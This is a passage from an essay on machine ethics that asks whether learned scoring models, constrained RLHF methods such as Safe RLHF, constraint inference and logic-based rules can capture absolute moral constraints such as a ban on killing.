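| 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | forbidden |
| 50 | 2 of 5 | 40% | forbidden |
| 500 | 3 of 5 | 60% | permitted |

A model trained on the majority label would learn to permit killing at 500, although two of the five judges believe in an absolute constraint. Training on the percentages keeps more information, but the pooled judgements look like a gradual trade-off, even though each judge either switches from "no" to "yes" at one number or never switches.

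The error could grow outside the range of the examples. From 5 to 500 lives, the log-odds of approval rise by about 0.9 for every tenfold increase in the number saved. A model that continued this trend would predict about 90% approval at 50,000 lives, but actual approval would stay at 60% because the other two judges never change their minds.

Human learners may also blend one another's views. In the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, people shift their moral weights towards those of people they value, which tends to average out differences across a society. An engineer could avoid this averaging by recording who gave each label and modelling each judge separately. That would preserve the two absolute constraints, at least within the range of cases the judges saw, but someone would still have to decide which judge the system should follow.

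### Can one score put a constraint first?

A model that ranks options often gives each one a single number and prefers the option with the higher number. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function* (1954) that some rankings cannot be represented this way.

Suppose an agent always prefers the option with the lower risk of killing someone, however small the difference, and considers benefits only when the risks are equal. If the risk can be any number from 0 to 1, no score can represent this ranking. At each level of risk, an option with a large benefit would have to score higher than one with none, which leaves a gap between the two scores. These gaps couldn't overlap, because every option with a lower risk would have to score higher than every option with a greater one. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction, a ratio of two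 whole numbers, that lies in no other gap. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there can't be a separate fraction for each level of risk.

With finitely many cases, the difficulty disappears. If every option saves at most 1,000 people and involves a whole number of killings, this score always puts fewer killings first:

score = people saved − 1,001 × killings

It is an ordinary sum with a penalty larger than any benefit on the list. A different score works even if there is no limit on the number of people saved:

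score = N / (N + 1) − killings

Here N is the number of people saved. Killing one person to save a million scores about −0.000001, while doing nothing scores 0. The benefit can approach 1 but never reach it, so it never outweighs the 1 point lost for a killing. A single score can therefore represent an absolute constraint, as long as the forbidden act doesn't come in continuous degrees. The drawback is that saving a million people scores only slightly higher than saving 1,000, even when nobody has to be killed.

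Debreu's result is therefore less damaging to machine ethics than it first appears. Few deontologists would give strict priority to even the smallest reduction in risk, because that would forbid driving a sick neighbour to hospital if staying at home were slightly less likely to kill someone. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so they never represent a continuous range.

Whether a system follows a constraint can depend more on how it uses its scores than on whether the scores represent the constraint. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' choice rule, an option's probability depends on its expected value but never reaches zero while the values are finite. A system that sampled its actions from these probabilities would occasionally take an option it ranked last. To follow a constraint, it would have to exclude forbidden options first or always choose the option with the highest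 score.

### Can every constraint be rewritten as a value?

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem, which they call consequentialising. To consequentialise a moral theory is to define "best outcome" so that the acts the theory permits are exactly those with the best outcomes. In *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), Jamie Dreier argued that this is possible for any moral theory. If he is right, a machine that maximised a suitable value could give the same verdicts as someone who believed in constraints.

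The hard cases are constraints that are agent-relative, meaning that they give each person a special concern with what that person does. Suppose Ann may not kill one person to stop Ben from killing two, and Ben may not kill one person to stop Ann from killing two. Now try to rank the outcomes in a single order that applies to both of them:

1. "Ann kills one" must rank below "Ben kills two", or Ann should kill.
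2. "Ben kills two" must rank below "Ben kills one", or Ben would have no reason to stop at one.
3. "Ben kills one" must rank below "Ann kills two", or Ben should kill.
4. "Ann kills two" must rank below "Ann kills one", or Ann would have no reason to stop at one.

Following the four steps puts "Ann kills one" below itself, so no such ranking exists.

Dreier's solution is to give each agent a different ranking. Ann's ranks one killing by Ann as worse than two by Ben, and Ben's reverses that order. Douglas Portmore defended this approach in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007). He thinks it keeps consequentialism's attractive idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the best available outcome, but avoids utilitarianism's counterintuitive verdicts.

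Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that consequentialism would be empty if every theory could count as a version of it. He proposes a stricter definition, under which a consequentialist theory must rank outcomes the same way for everyone and must never leave an agent without a permissible option. A theory with agent-relative constraints fails the first condition.

Part of this dispute is about what to call "consequentialism", which makes no difference to a machine's verdicts. But the example of Ann and Ben implies that a model scoring outcomes can't learn this kind of constraint from any number of examples unless its input identifies whose decision is being judged. Given "Ann kills one person to stop Ben from killing two", it can score Ann's killing and Ben's killings differently.

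A model could match a believer in constraints on every case and still differ in its reasons. It would label a killing wrong because the act scores badly, while Nozick would call it wrong because the victim has a right not to be killed.

### Learning a separate cost with a limit

Engineers can also avoid combining harm and benefit in one learned score. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai, Pan and colleagues, does this for chatbots. People compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also label each answer as safe or unsafe. One model learns a reward from the first set of comparisons. Another learns a cost from the second, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. The chatbot's training then has this aim:

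maximise average reward, provided that average cost ≤ d

The developers choose the limit, d. To enforce it, the training procedure maximises reward − λ × cost, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average cost is below. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the team's test questions fell from about 53% to under 3%.

This approach has an advantage over the models fitted to the Moral Machine, because nobody has to infer from people's trade-offs how heavily to penalise harm. But during training, the chatbot still learns to maximise a sum that includes a penalty for harm.

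The limit also applies to the average cost across answers. With d = 0, 999 harmless answers with a cost of −1 each would offset one answer with a cost of 999. Forbidding negative costs doesn't solve the problem if the limit is above zero. Suppose each killing has a cost of 1 and the average cost may not exceed 0.001. A system that made a million decisions could kill 1,000 people and stay within the limit. Because it was also maximising reward, it would tend to kill where the benefits were greatest.

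A side-constraint applies to every act, so sparing 999 people doesn't make killing another permissible. A limit on average cost would be this strict only if costs could never be negative and the limit were zero, since any chance of a killing would then push the average above the limit. Even then, the system would be only as reliable as the learned cost, which might be wrong about unfamiliar harms.

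Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the first problem as "safety compensation", in which overcautious answers to some requests make up for unsafe answers to others. They apply the safety requirement to each request separately, which is much closer to a side-constraint. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a statistical test that a trained model must pass. This reduces the chance that a model exceeds the limit unnoticed, but the limit still applies to average cost.

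### Inferring constraints from behaviour

What people avoid doing can also be evidence of a constraint. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) extends research on how people infer others' beliefs and desires from their actions to cover norms as well. If people with different goals all avoid the same thing, a shared norm may explain this better than a shared dislike.

Scobee and Sastry developed a related method for machines in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Given a known goal, such as reaching a destination quickly, it searches for the prohibitions that make people's observed behaviour most likely. Suppose ten routes are equally good but people use only four. Assuming the other six are forbidden raises the probability of each observed trip from 1/10 to 1/4, so three trips favour the prohibition by 15.6 to 1, just as three violations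 favoured the narrower rule.

Unlike a classifier trained on labels, this method learns from the choices people don't make. But it has the same trouble determining how strong a prohibition is. If nobody crosses a hospital garden to save two minutes, people may believe that crossing is forbidden, or they may just think that saving two minutes isn't a good enough reason to cross. An observer could tell which only by seeing what people do when the short cut would save much more, perhaps a life. Researchers can't ethically create the corresponding test for killing, and the few real cases are usually too complicated to compare.

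### Writing the principles in logic

Kim and colleagues, who criticised using Moral Machine preferences as a source of ethics, have a more basic objection to all learning of this kind. A description of what people do or believe doesn't by itself imply what anyone ought to do. Most people cheat a little, for example, but that doesn't make cheating right. Engineers could leave bad behaviour out of the training data, but they would be relying on their own ethical principles, which they ought to state and justify.

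Their own proposal rests on three principles:

- **Generalisation:** a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons did the same. Someone who steals a watch because it is easy fails this test, because shops would add security if everyone did it.
- **Autonomy:** nobody may adopt a plan that they must believe is incompatible with another person's ethical plans, unless that person consents.
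- **Utility:** an act must produce at least as much expected benefit as any available alternative that passes the other two tests.

The third principle gives the system the structure of a side-constraint, because an option that violates someone's autonomy drops out before anyone compares benefits.

Their driving example also shows a problem with the test, which could pass an act with a 99% chance of killing someone but would fail an act certain to kill. In the example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Failing to brake violates autonomy because it is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Braking passes because the driver can rationally believe that a crash with the car behind is avoidable, even if avoiding it is improbable.

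The switch case is difficult too. Diverting the trolley is incompatible with the lone worker's plans, and leaving it alone is incompatible with the plans of the five. If leaving it alone counts as a plan, as failing to brake does, neither option seems to pass. Kim's group acknowledge that they have simplified the principles and left several complications to other work, since their main aim is to show how ethical principles and facts fit together, but a working system would need those details.

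The usual objection to hand-written rules is that they are brittle, because the people who write them can't foresee every case. Whoever writes "do not kill" has to define killing and decide, for example, whether turning off a ventilator counts. A mistake in the definition could permit a killing or stop a doctor from treating a patient. Models trained on judged cases handle varied cases better, as Delphi did with its verdicts on killing bears.

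The two methods could be combined, with a model learning from examples to recognise killings and a written rule excluding any option it recognised as one. The Delphi hybrid also combined learned verdicts with rules, but it let the verdicts outweigh the rules, whereas here the rule would have strict priority. The examples would then have to teach only what the constraint covers, not that it is absolute. The system would still permit any killing the model failed to recognise, and someone could seek its approval for a killing by describing the act in misleading terms.

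A program could also write the rule. According to Kim and colleagues, Anderson and Anderson's GenEth derives a general principle from ethicists' judgements about particular cases, including how far each action satisfies or violates certain duties. Because the principle is explicit, people can read it and check whether it permits killing to save enough lives. But if none of the ethicists' cases involved more than five lives, the program, like any other learner, would have no evidence about larger numbers. Kim and colleagues also object that ethicists disagree and that their intuitions need some independent justification.

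*Learning social rules* suggests that people repair a flawed rule by asking what it is for, much as legislators close a loophole. A machine that could do this might be less brittle, but it would need a correct account of the constraint's purpose. If killing is forbidden to reduce the number of deaths, the rule should have an exception whenever killing one person would save two, but that exception would defeat a rule meant to respect each person's claim not to be killed.
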